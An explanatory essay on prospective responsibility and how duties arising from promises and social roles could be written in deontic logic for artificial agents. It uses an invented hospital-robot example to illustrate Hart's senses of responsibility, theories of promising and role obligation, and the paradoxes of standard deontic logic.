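# Prospective responsibility for artificial agents: writing duties from agreements and roles in deontic logic

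## What is prospective responsibility, and what would it mean for a machine to reason about it?

Prospective, or forward-looking, responsibility is responsibility for something still to be done. A nurse is responsible for the patients on the ward tonight, and a courier is responsible for delivering a parcel on Friday. Philosophers distinguish it from retrospective, or backward-looking, responsibility, which concerns what has already happened and usually comes up when people blame or praise someone. Many prospective responsibilities come from an explicit agreement, such as the courier's agreement to deliver the parcel, or from a social role, such as being the nurse on shift.

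Deontic logic is the family of logics for reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. Some computer scientists want to write duties in such a logic so that an artificial agent can work out for itself what it has to do. An artificial agent here is a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue goals. Calling a machine an agent in this sense does not imply that it is a moral agent, and whether a machine can hold a duty at all is a separate dispute.

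### Before and after the event

Suppose a courier agrees on Monday to deliver a parcel by Friday. On Wednesday she is responsible for the delivery in the sense that she still has to make it, and nobody has done anything wrong. On Saturday the parcel has still not come, and the customer asks who is responsible, meaning who should answer for the past failure.

Writers on the logic of responsibility define prospective responsibility as a kind of duty. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) equates forward-looking responsibility with an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs, and *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines prospective responsibility more narrowly, as an obligation, grounded in a role, to guard others against harms from one's own activities.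 This narrower definition fits a factory owner better than a courier, whose duty is to deliver a parcel, while the wider definition covers both.

The Wednesday (prospective) and Saturday (retrospective) senses are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* notes that people tend to hold someone responsible when she has failed in a duty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the stronger claim that prospective responsibility determines the scope of retrospective responsibility. The customer has grounds for complaint on Saturday because the courier accepted the Friday deadline.

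Still, these senses of responsibility do not always apply together. If a flood closes the only road, the courier fails in her duty, but few people would blame her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes liability without blame: someone who hires a car may have to pay part of the repair bill after an accident that was not her fault, because she agreed to that in the contract. Blame and liability to pay may need different justifications. This is convenient when designing a machine, because a program can work out its next task without a theory of blame.

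Most existing work, however, is about retrospective responsibility. The two 2023 papers on logic define forward-looking responsibility but then set it aside to study the backward-looking kind. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers have also focused mostly on moral agency and retrospective responsibility.

### Hart's four senses

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the meanings of "responsible" in a 1967 article, reprinted in his *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He began with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship and everyone else aboard. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* goes through the story sense by sense.

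| Sense | What it means | In the captain's story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-responsibility | Having the duties that go with a place or office in a social organisation | As captain he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew |
| Causal responsibility | Being the cause of an outcome; storms and faulty parts can have it too | He was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always said the winter storms were |
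| Liability-responsibility | Being open to punishment, a claim for damages or moral blame | A criminal court and a civil court found against him, and he is morally responsible for the deaths |
| Capacity-responsibility | Having the mental abilities that make it fair to hold someone to account | There were rumours of insanity, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions |

Prospective responsibility belongs in the first row. Causal and liability-responsibility normally concern an outcome that has already happened, although a person can accept liability in advance, as the car hirer does. Capacity-responsibility is neither prospective nor retrospective, because it is a condition someone must meet before the other judgements make sense.

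The fit with the first row is slightly loose. Cowley (2013), in *Role-responsibility*, treats responsibility that comes with a role as one kind of prospective responsibility, which leaves room for duties that everybody has, such as looking after one's own health. Hart also used "role" broadly. When two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, Hart calls each of them role-responsible for his share. On that usage, duties from agreements and duties from standing offices are both role-responsibilities, even though they arise in different ways.

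Hart also doubted that every duty of a role should be called a "responsibility". A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but it would be odd to call the litter his responsibility. Hart guessed, without much confidence, that responsibilities are the larger and more complex duties, which need care over a long period. Boxer finds this plausible but doubts that using the word for all duties would do much harm. There is little reason to make Hart's distinction in a logic of obligation, because a formula can express both small and large duties.

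Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objects that Hart's account focuses too much on blame and neglects something more basic, a person's ability to explain why she acted as she did. This objection applies mainly to the backward-looking senses of responsibility and leaves role-responsibility largely intact.

### Task responsibility

Engineers often use a more specific notion, *task responsibility*. An agent has task responsibility for a result when someone has assigned it that result and left it some freedom over how to achieve it. The courier may choose her route and her day, provided the parcel arrives by Friday. Goodin (2010), in *Apportioning responsibilities*, contrasts task responsibility with blame responsibility and argues that the first is better for dividing up a joint endeavour.

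The definition requires that the agent have some freedom to decide what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people do not usually call a dutiful child responsible, because the child obeys rather than judging for himself what he ought to do. Similarly, a conveyor belt moves parcels but has no task responsibility for them, because it makes no decisions.

*Towards Forward Responsibility in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to software agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper, a responsibility is a task that groups several goals under one topic. For example, a household robot's responsibility for cleaning contains the goals of a clean bathroom and a clean bedroom. The agent uses its responsibilities to help select what to work on.

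### Why anyone wants a machine to do this

In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues argue that discussion of how autonomous systems ought to behave had been too abstract to help anyone build one. They wanted a concept with substantial philosophical, social and legal content that also had existing formal models and reasoning tools. They propose responsibility as that concept and set out a research agenda that divides the open problems into prospective and retrospective ones.

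The first prospective problem is reliability. Suppose a program consists of three agents, and only agent A has task responsibility for updating a certain value. If A fails, no other agent can correct the value. The system has a backup if its designers give at least two coordinated agents some degree of responsibility for the update. Writing down each agent's responsibilities in advance lets designers find single points of failure.

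The second problem concerns teams of people and machines in which a machine sometimes acts alone and sometimes under close human direction. As control passes back and forth, the team needs a way to track who is accountable for which decisions.

These problems lead Yazdanpanah and colleagues to propose what they call responsibility-aware agents. An ordinary planning program compares its options by measures such as the time or energy they take. A responsibility-aware agent would have an additional unit that represents its own responsibilities and those of others, and also weighs the options against these. They also want tools for cases in which two norms conflict. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital. Keeping to a safe speed risks harming the passenger through delay, but going faster breaks a safety norm.

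The agenda is a short paper from a conference track for speculative ideas, and it reports no working system. It ties prospective responsibility closely to ability, meaning which agents could bring a situation about or prevent it. Ability is relevant, but it is not enough to determine who is responsible. Many couriers could deliver the parcel by Friday, but only one agreed to, and a program needs to know about that agreement to identify her as the responsible one.

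A project at the universities of Manchester and Leeds took up the philosophical side. The University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* record dates it from January 2022 to June 2024 and lists funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body. The project was motivated by the view, stated on the University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* page, that simple principles such as good and bad or right and wrong are not enough to capture high-level decisions by autonomous systems. The page gives no argument for this, but a hospital ward can illustrate it. Almost every delivery there is a good thing to do, so the label "good" does not help a robot find out which delivery is its own or which is due first. The project aimed at a framework that philosophers could justify and engineers could implement and verify, in which responsibilities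 would drive an agent's decisions. How far this could go was an open question even to the organisers, who asked in the announcement of their September 2023 workshop, *Formalising Responsibility*, in what ways the different notions of responsibility "can be codified or made programmable".

Clear duties may also help after an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients during the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. A record of each person's duties would have given them a place to start.

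### What the translation has to do

Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. If *p* stands for a sentence such as "the door is locked", then O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*", P*p* means "it is permissible that *p*", and F*p* means "it is forbidden that *p*". Forbidding an unlocked door is the same as requiring a locked one, and whatever is not forbidden is permissible. Because O*p* describes what ought to be the case, it can be true even when the door is unlocked.

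The translation is meant to let the agent *derive* its obligations from facts and general rules. The facts might be that it has accepted a certain request or holds a certain post, and the rules connect facts of those kinds with obligations. The agent should reach conclusions of the form O*p* and then act on them. Philosophers disagree about why a promise or a post binds anybody, but the agent can derive its duties without settling that question, so long as the rules state correctly when a duty exists and what it requires.

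Deriving duties from rules has a practical advantage over giving a machine a fixed list of tasks. A programmer who installs a delivery robot in March cannot know what a nurse will ask of it in June. But the programmer can write a rule that accepted requests create obligations, and the robot can apply it when the nurse makes a request.

### A night shift

In this invented example, a hospital robot, R, works the night shift as a medicine courier. The role gives R two standing duties, to keep the drug trolley locked whenever it is unattended and to bring any urgently requested item within 10 minutes. At 21:00 a nurse, Ana, asks R to deliver a dose of medicine for Mr Bell by 22:00, and R accepts. At 21:50 a doctor calls urgently for another item. The dose takes 8 minutes to deliver and the urgent item takes 9.

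A first attempt at translation gives three obligations:

- O(the trolley is locked), at every moment when the trolley is unattended;
- O(Mr Bell's dose arrives by 22:00), from the moment R accepts Ana's request;
- O(the urgent item arrives by 22:00), from the moment the doctor calls.

The first and third obligations come from R's role, and the second comes from its agreement with Ana. By Hart's rough test, the whole night shift would be R's sphere of responsibility, and the single dose would be only a duty within it. The dose is still a small example of task responsibility. R was free to deliver it at any time between 21:00 and 21:50, and waiting during that time broke none of the three obligations.

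The doctor's call takes away most of that freedom. R can still deliver Mr Bell's dose on time if it sets off by 21:52, or the urgent item if it sets off by 21:51, but it cannot do both, because the two jobs together take 17 minutes and only 10 remain. Whichever R delivers first will arrive on time, the dose at 21:58 or the urgent item at 21:59, and the other will arrive at 22:07, seven minutes late.

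## How do agreements and social roles create duties?

Moral philosophers disagree about why a promise or a role binds anyone. This matters to a programmer because each account makes the duty depend on different facts. On one theory of promising, the hospital robot R would need information about what words it and Ana exchanged. On another, it would also need information about what Ana believes. The example assumes that a robot can make a promise.

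### What is puzzling about promises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts promises with duties such as not harming people, which everyone owes to everyone else without choosing to. Making a promise is voluntary, and whoever makes one owes performance only to the person who received it. Promises also seem to create duties out of words alone. When R promised at 21:00 to bring Mr Bell's dose by 22:00, it gained a duty it hadn't had a moment before, although nothing else on the ward had changed.

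The philosopher David Hume found it mysterious that a promise could create a duty. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739–40), he compared promising to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words change bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

### Promising as a social practice

Hume looked for an act of mind that could produce the obligation of a promise. Resolving to do something does not bind anyone. Wanting to do it is not necessary for a promise, because people can promise with open reluctance. Willing the action cannot produce the obligation either, because the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume thought impossible. He held that obligations depend on moral feelings, which nobody can change by deciding to.

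Hume concluded that people invented promising because it was useful. In his example, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither is kind enough to help for nothing or trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. A form of words that expresses a promise solves this problem, because anyone who uses it and then fails to perform must expect that nobody will trust him again. Hume therefore held that self-interest is the original reason to keep promises, and that moral disapproval of breaking them develops later.

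The theory that promising exists to give people security explains why a speaker who secretly intends to break his word still has to keep it, while a speaker who is obviously joking does not.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that the central rule of promising is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. He held that this rule does not create a moral duty by itself. The duty also depends on a principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. On this view, someone who breaks a promise takes unfair advantage of the trust that other people maintain by keeping their own promises.

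The American philosopher John Searle used the same practice to attack the thesis that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a derivation in five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
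4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Getting from 1 to 2 requires the further premise that the right conditions for a promise hold, and getting from 2 to 3 requires the premise that every promise is an act of placing oneself under an obligation. As Teo Grünberg explains, the last two steps also need the premise that other things are equal. Searle admitted that judging whether other things are equal often involves values, but he denied that it must.

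*Facts, Promising and Obligation* (1975) denies that facts alone settle whether someone has promised, which is an earlier step in Searle's argument. It accepts that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can outweigh. In *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (2018), Butchard and D'Amico defend Searle by stressing his idea of constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. On Searle's view, nobody could promise without the rules of promising, just as nobody could hit a home run without the rules of baseball.

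A programmer can avoid this dispute because her rule about accepted requests already supplies the missing premise. The step from 1 to 2, which treats an utterance as a promise, resembles what logicians call a count-as rule.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon raised the main objection to the practice theory, arguing that it misidentifies the victim. If R never brings the dose, Ana has a complaint that other people don't. But if the wrong consists in exploiting the practice, R seems to wrong everyone who maintains it.

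Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) replied with a hybrid theory in which the practice explains why there is an obligation, and Ana's disappointed expectation explains why R wrongs her in particular. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) tries to answer the objection without appealing to expectations. On its account, each participant benefits from the practice and contributes to it, and her contribution gives her a claim to the benefits. Ana therefore has a claim of her own, but the theory may leave out people who have never contributed, such as small children.

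### Promising as giving assurance

In his encyclopedia entry, Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts the practice theory with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His own version of that view, which he calls Principle F, does not mention a practice of promising at all. It has roughly these conditions:

- A deliberately gives B the expectation that X will get done by A, except if B agrees to let A off.
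- A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
- A acts in order to give the assurance, and has good reason to think it has worked.
- A and B each know about the other's relevant intentions and beliefs.

A must then do X unless B consents otherwise or there is a special justification for not doing it. This duty is meant to protect people from manipulation, and it applies even if B would lose nothing by relying on A.

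Critics object that the theory is circular. Ana's obvious reason for expecting the dose is that R promised to bring it and therefore has to. But under Principle F, R has to bring it only because Ana has come to expect it, so R's obligation cannot be the reason she came to expect it.

A general practice of keeping promises could supply the missing reason, but Scanlon wanted a theory that did not depend on such a practice. Abraham Roth (2016) suggests instead that Ana accepts the promise by *intending* that R bring the dose. Someone who intends to go for a walk normally believes, without needing evidence, that she will go. Roth thinks Ana's expectation can arise the same way. The comparison is somewhat strained, because Ana does not control R the way a person controls her own walking.

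Scanlon also discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his latest one. If no one expects him to keep it, Principle F seems to imply that he does not have to. This result would be awkward if applied to a hospital robot, because the robot would have fewer duties the less the nurses trusted it.

### Promising as a normative power

A normative power is the ability to change duties, rights or statuses by an act intended to change them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people have such a power when it is valuable for them to have it. The power to promise is valuable because it lets people commit themselves to others, which makes cooperation easier and gives them more control over their lives.

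David Owens argues that people also want authority over one another for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. Owens thinks I often want this right in addition to wanting to know how I will get home. Hart made a similar suggestion in 1955, describing the person who receives a promise as having a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other's will in some specific matter. On this view, Ana can release R from the duty to bring the dose because she has authority over whether R must bring it.

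The main objection is again Hume's, that deciding to have an obligation cannot create one. Raz can reply that R's decision is not enough on its own, because the power also depends on the value of people having it. A second objection is that people can lack an ability that would be valuable to have, such as flying. A defender of Raz can answer that flying depends on physics, whereas what people owe one another depends at least partly on what is good for them. It remains controversial whether this is enough to establish a power without any social practice behind it.

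This theory is the closest of the three to a computer program, because a recognised act by someone entitled to perform it changes a list of duties. Formal models of institutional power and social commitments have the same structure, and using it does not require accepting Raz's explanation of where the power comes from.

### Roles one chooses and roles one is born into

R's trolley duty comes from its post, not from a promise to anyone on the ward. Michael Hardimon's article "Role Obligations" (1994) gives the best-known philosophical account of such duties. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function fixes the requirement's content, and the role also gives the requirement its force. His examples include the political role of citizen, the family role of sister and the occupational role of bus driver.

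Hardimon distinguishes contractual roles from noncontractual ones. A bus driver signs on for her job, while sisters and most citizens are born into their roles. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, the driver has to do her job because she signed on for it, and it is doubtful whether noncontractual roles create obligations at all. He considers this a distorted picture of morality and thinks a role that someone did not choose can still bind her if she would accept it on reflection. He also emphasises identification with a role, as when a nurse thinks of herself as a nurse and treats a nurse's duties as reasons to act.

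According to the article's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, he rejects the doctrine that role obligations are comprehensive and transparent. Knowing one's role is therefore not always enough to know what to do.

### The voluntarist objection

Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, describes voluntarism as the view that only our own voluntary acts can bind us to obey. Simmons (2000) had earlier defended a voluntarist account of roles against Hardimon in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, arguing that a version of the standard view is true and is standard for that reason.

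In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) calls the tasks that go with a position "positional duties". A restaurant dishwasher has them, and a leader of the Gestapo had them in the same sense, so a positional duty does not by itself show that anyone morally ought to do anything.

Simmons tests this on cases where a position does seem to create a moral duty. A president who neglects his office deserves blame. But if Congress could appoint anyone it liked and forced you to serve against your will, you would not deserve the same blame for doing the job badly. Simmons infers that the ordinary president has a moral duty because he voluntarily undertook the job.

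An army medic who leaves a tent full of wounded soldiers to spend the afternoon in a bar acts wrongly, even if the army conscripted him. Simmons explains this by saying that everyone has a duty to help people in need. The medic's training makes him better able to help, but his moral duty does not come from his post. By contrast, an American civilian whom the British navy seized and forced into service in the eighteenth century had all the positional duties of a seaman, but Simmons thinks it absurd to suppose that he was morally required to perform them because of his position.

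He claims that every apparent counterexample is like the president or the medic, in that either the person agreed to do the job or the moral duty would exist without the job. The argument depends on this generalisation, and the obvious way to challenge it is with family roles.

Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, argues that many roles bind people who did not choose them, and that most people experience their duties to parents or siblings as serious moral obligations. She also claims that a commanding officer owes her soldiers more care than she would owe strangers in similar danger, so a general duty to help does not fully explain what she owes them. Simmons could answer that the officer volunteered, but a daughter did not volunteer for her duties to her ageing parents, so he would have to find another source for those duties or deny that they are real.

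Rawls gives another reply. *Special Ties and Natural Duties* explains that he held people have a natural duty to do their part in a reasonably just social scheme, whether or not they have agreed to. This rejects the claim that only consent can bind, but it does not refute Simmons's narrower point about institutional rules, because the moral duty still comes from the justice of the scheme and not from the rules alone.

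*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* defends identification with a role as another source of duty. On this view, someone who identifies with her role has a weighty reason to perform its duties, because doing so gives her life meaning and is a form of self-determination. This helps explain the duties of a devoted sister, but it is less helpful for a sister who does not care about being one.

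In *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, Klosko (2024) considers Laura Valentini's proposal that social norms create obligations through respect for people's agency. He objects that the resulting requirements are weak, much weaker than the duty to obey the law seems to be.

For ordinary jobs the disagreement makes little practical difference. Hardimon and Simmons both think that a nurse who freely took her job has to do it, although Simmons traces the duty to her undertaking. R's case is less clear, because the hospital assigned R to its post. The trolley rule is certainly a positional duty, and a programmer can represent it as one without claiming that it has moral force.

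### How the two sources differ

A promissory duty begins with an exchange between particular parties, here Ana's request and R's acceptance. Role duties can exist before anybody has them, since a hospital can write a job description for a post it has never filled. Whoever takes up the post acquires them. R therefore needs a record of what it has agreed to and who holds which post.

The person who received a promise can normally cancel it. Thomas Hobbes concluded that nobody can bind himself by a promise to himself, since he could release himself whenever he liked. Ana can release R from its promise to deliver the dose, but she cannot excuse it from locking the trolley, which is a duty of its role. Only someone with authority over the role can do that, and this is often not the person who occupies it.

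Russell (2025) gives a real example in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*. In November 2007 a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed for maintenance, and inspectors learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor produced isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Linda Keen, the head of the nuclear regulator, refused to approve reopening. She said that her role allowed her to consider only safety, while Parliament was entitled to weigh safety against the shortage. Parliament then passed emergency legislation to restart the reactor. Russell thinks Keen was right, because a role can require its occupant to set aside reasons she would otherwise have to consider. Her refusal would be hard to defend if a role only added reasons to be weighed with all the others.

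Duties from roles are often vaguer than duties from agreements. Ana asked for one dose, for one patient, by 22:00, whereas the content of a role duty can depend on local custom. Moreau observes that filial piety in Chinese families traditionally requires even adult children to obey their parents on all important matters, while North Americans often recognise far fewer duties to parents. Even the trolley rule, which looks precise, requires someone to decide whether a trolley is unattended when a nurse is standing across the corridor. Promises have unstated limits too, such as Rawls's excusing conditions.

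Suppose R breaks down at 21:30 and another robot takes over its post. The new robot immediately has the trolley duty, because that duty belongs to the position. It has no duty to deliver Mr Bell's medicine, because it has not promised Ana anything. If the hospital wants Mr Bell to get his medicine on time, it should add a rule that a replacement takes over accepted errands, which would make delivering the dose part of the new robot's role.

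Coercion usually voids a promise, but philosophers have found it hard to say exactly why. Hume noted that a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon has to pay, while a man who promises money to a robber does not, even though both act from fear. He explained the difference by public interest, since society benefits when people can hire surgeons. Fraud can also void a promise, for example when someone lies about what the other party is agreeing to. A promise cannot make some acts obligatory, and Simmons gives the example of murder.

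Coercion and fraud matter for roles as well. The navy forced the American civilian into his post, and a recruiter might lie to a volunteer about what a job involves. A role can also be unjust in itself. Moreau holds that a role obligation can be a moral obligation only if it is consistent with respect for everyone's equal value, including that of the person who has it. An unjust role may still have formal duties, and Collins's *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* discusses when the people in such a role have a duty to change them.

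### What a translation has to record

These differences determine what information R needs about each duty. It has to know who must act and to whom they owe it, what has to happen and under what condition, and whether there is a deadline. It also needs the source of the duty, so that it can check whether the promise or appointment was valid, and it needs to know who can change or cancel the duty. For R's promise and its trolley duty, the record looks like this:

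| Element | Promise to Ana | Trolley duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bearer | R | Whoever holds the post of medicine courier, currently R |
| Counterparty | Ana | The hospital |
| Content | Mr Bell's dose arrives | The drug trolley is locked |
| Condition | None after R accepts | The trolley is unattended |
| Deadline | 22:00 | None; it applies at every moment when the condition holds |
| Source | Ana's request and R's acceptance at 21:00 | The rules of the post and R's assignment to it |
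| Who may change or cancel it | Ana can cancel it; Ana and R can agree new terms | Whoever has authority over the post's rules |

R made the promise to Ana, so she is the counterparty, even though Mr Bell benefits from it. He may have a separate claim to proper care from the hospital.

R could use the last row at 21:50, when the doctor calls. If Ana agrees to move her deadline to 22:10, R can make both deliveries on time, the urgent item at 21:59 and Mr Bell's dose at 22:07. Ana cannot extend the 10-minute limit for urgent items, because it belongs to R's post.

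## What does the simplest logic of obligation capture, and where does it fail?

R's record lists its duties, but R also needs rules for drawing conclusions from them. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest and most studied set of such rules. It is a slightly stronger version of a system that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. An earlier attempt, by Ernst Mally in 1926, failed because "it ought to be that *p*" and "*p*" were provably equivalent in his system, so nobody could ever violate a duty (Pasotti, 2015, *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*).

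### The system

The language of SDL has sentence letters such as *p* and *q*, the signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), and the operator O, which can stand in front of any sentence. The permission P*p* abbreviates ¬O¬*p*, and the prohibition F*p* abbreviates O¬*p*. The arrow is a material conditional, which means *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Some of the problems discussed below come from this definition.

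The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives these axioms and rules:

- All tautologies of ordinary propositional logic are theorems, and *q* follows from *p* and *p* → *q* (modus ponens).
- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional ought to hold and its first part ought to hold, its second part ought to hold too.
- Axiom D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something ought to be so, its opposite is not also obligatory.
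- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

Necessitation oddly implies that the dose ought either to arrive or not to arrive. Von Wright rejected it for this reason, but most logicians accept it as a harmless convenience. It yields a useful rule, here called inheritance: if *p* → *q* is a theorem, so is O*p* → O*q*. Necessitation turns the theorem *p* → *q* into O(*p* → *q*), and K then gives O*p* → O*q*.

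Logicians interpret the formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world *w*, an accessibility relation picks out the worlds that are ideal relative to *w*, where everything that ought to be so at *w* is so. O*p* is true at *w* when *p* is true in all these ideal worlds, and P*p* is true at *w* when *p* is true in at least one of them.

The relation has to be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal world. This guarantees axiom D, because if O*p* and O¬*p* were both true at *w*, then *p* and ¬*p* would both be true in some ideal world, which is impossible. But *w* does not have to be one of its own ideal worlds, so O*p* can be true at *w* even when *p* is false there.

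### R's duties as formulas

Let *d* mean "Mr Bell's dose arrives by 22:00", *l* mean "the trolley is locked whenever it is unattended" and *u* mean "the urgent item arrives by 22:00". R's three duties are then O*d*, O*l* and O*u*.

Suppose the dose is in the pharmacy, and let *c* mean "R collects the dose from the pharmacy". The dose cannot arrive unless R collects it, so the programmer adds O(*d* → *c*). K then gives O*d* → O*c*, and since O*d* is true, so is O*c*. R now has an obligation to collect the dose even though Ana never mentioned the pharmacy, which is the kind of conclusion R's designers want.

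### Ross's paradox

Inheritance also produces stranger conclusions. Since *d* → (*d* ∨ ¬*l*) is a tautology, O*d* implies O(*d* ∨ ¬*l*), meaning "R ought to deliver the dose or leave the trolley unlocked". The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published this puzzle in 1941, using the example that if someone ought to mail a letter, they ought to mail it or burn it. The 2010 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that burning the letter would fulfil the derived obligation. If they did not mail the letter, they would break that obligation by not burning it.

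The formula is true because the dose arrives in every ideal world. It is less alarming than the English sentence because it does not permit R to leave the trolley unlocked, since O*l* is still true. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, report that people usually attribute the paradox to the meaning of "or" in natural language. Pasotti similarly holds that "or" suggests a choice, and notes that authors disagree about whether the result is a paradox.

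Permission suggests the same kind of choice. If Ana tells R that it may take the lift or the ramp, R may take either one. SDL does not allow this inference from P(*p* ∨ *q*), and adding it would mean that if R were permitted to do one thing, it would be permitted to do everything. Inheritance already gives P(*p* ∨ *q*) from P*p* for any *q*, and the added inference would then give P*q*.

As far as the logic goes, the problem does seem to come from the word "or", but a careless program could still go wrong. Suppose R has missed the deadline for the dose and tries to break as few as possible of the obligations O*d*, O*l* and O(*d* ∨ ¬*l*). If it keeps the trolley locked, it breaks O*d* and O(*d* ∨ ¬*l*). If it leaves the trolley unlocked, it breaks O*d* and O*l*. It breaks two either way, so by this count it has no reason to lock the trolley. The program should count only the original duties,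 but the formulas don't mark which ones those are.

### Chisholm's paradox

A more serious problem concerns what an agent should do after failing in a duty. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as a duty to apologise for breaking a promise, comes into force when another obligation has been violated. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but does not go. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming, but if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.

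The hospital might have similar rules about alerts. Let *a* mean "R sends a missed-dose alert".

- Delivery duty: R ought to deliver the dose on time. O*d*
- False-alarm rule: it ought to be that if R delivers on time, it does not send an alert. O(*d* → ¬*a*)
- Alert rule: if R does not deliver on time, it ought to send an alert. ¬*d* → O*a*
- Fact: R does not deliver on time. ¬*d*

Nothing about these sentences seems contradictory in English, but SDL yields a contradiction from the formulas:

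1. The false-alarm rule and K give O*d* → O¬*a*.
2. With the delivery duty, this gives O¬*a*: R ought not to send an alert.
3. The alert rule and the fact give O*a*: R ought to send an alert.
4. Axiom D turns O*a* into ¬O¬*a*, which contradicts step 2.

O covers the whole conditional in the false-alarm rule but only the second part in the alert rule. The programmer could try either placement in each rule, which gives four combinations.

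| False-alarm rule | Alert rule | Logical result | What R derives about the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O(*d* → ¬*a*) | ¬*d* → O*a* | Contradiction | Both O*a* and O¬*a* |
| O(*d* → ¬*a*) | O(¬*d* → *a*) | The alert rule follows from the delivery duty | O¬*a* |
| *d* → O¬*a* | ¬*d* → O*a* | The false-alarm rule follows from the fact | O*a* |
| *d* → O¬*a* | O(¬*d* → *a*) | Both rules follow from the other sentences | Neither |

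In English, none of the four sentences follows from the others, so none should in the formal version. But O(¬*d* → *a*) follows from O*d* by inheritance, because *d* → (¬*d* → *a*) is a tautology. For the same reason, O*d* implies O(¬*d* → ¬*a*), which looks like a rule against sending an alert after a missed dose. Likewise, ¬*d* implies both *d* → O¬*a* and *d* → O*a*, because a material conditional with a false first part is true.

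With the combination *d* → O¬*a* and ¬*d* → O*a*, R can derive that it ought to send the alert when it misses the dose. But O*d* is still true, and together with O*a* it gives O(*d* ∧ *a*), so R ought to deliver the dose on time and also report it missed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this result under the name "pragmatic oddity". It means that R sends a false alarm in every ideal world, though it is not a contradiction.

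Giving up axiom D does not help much either. Without D, O*a* and O¬*a* no longer contradict each other. But *a* → (¬*a* → *r*) is a tautology for any sentence *r*, so O*a* implies O(¬*a* → *r*) by inheritance. K and O¬*a* then give O*r*. A single pair of opposed obligations therefore makes everything both obligatory and forbidden (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Duties that conflict

Agents can also acquire conflicting obligations without breaking any duty. Suppose that after agreeing to deliver the dose by 22:00, R agrees to a pharmacist's request to hold it until 23:00. The two promises are represented by O*d* and O¬*d*, which contradict each other by axiom D. Anything follows from a contradiction, so R can also derive that it ought to leave the trolley unlocked, even though neither promise has anything to do with locking the trolley.

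The conflict at 21:50 is less direct because *d* and *u* are not negations of each other. SDL does not represent time, so the ideal worlds may include one in which R delivered the dose at 21:10 and had time for the urgent item. O*d* and O*u* are then consistent, but together they imply O(*d* ∧ *u*), an obligation that R can no longer meet.

The programmer could instead count only the worlds that R can still bring about at 21:50. The two items never both arrive on time in these worlds, so she adds O¬(*d* ∧ *u*), which is equivalent to O(*d* → ¬*u*). By K, this and O*d* imply O¬*u*, which contradicts O*u* by axiom D. R therefore has either an impossible instruction or an inconsistent theory.

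When two obligations conflict, SDL cannot express that one outweighs the other, even if the priority is obvious. In an example from the 2010 Stanford entry, the need to rush a choking child to hospital outweighs a lunch appointment. Logics with defeasible rules, which allow exceptions, can represent such priorities.

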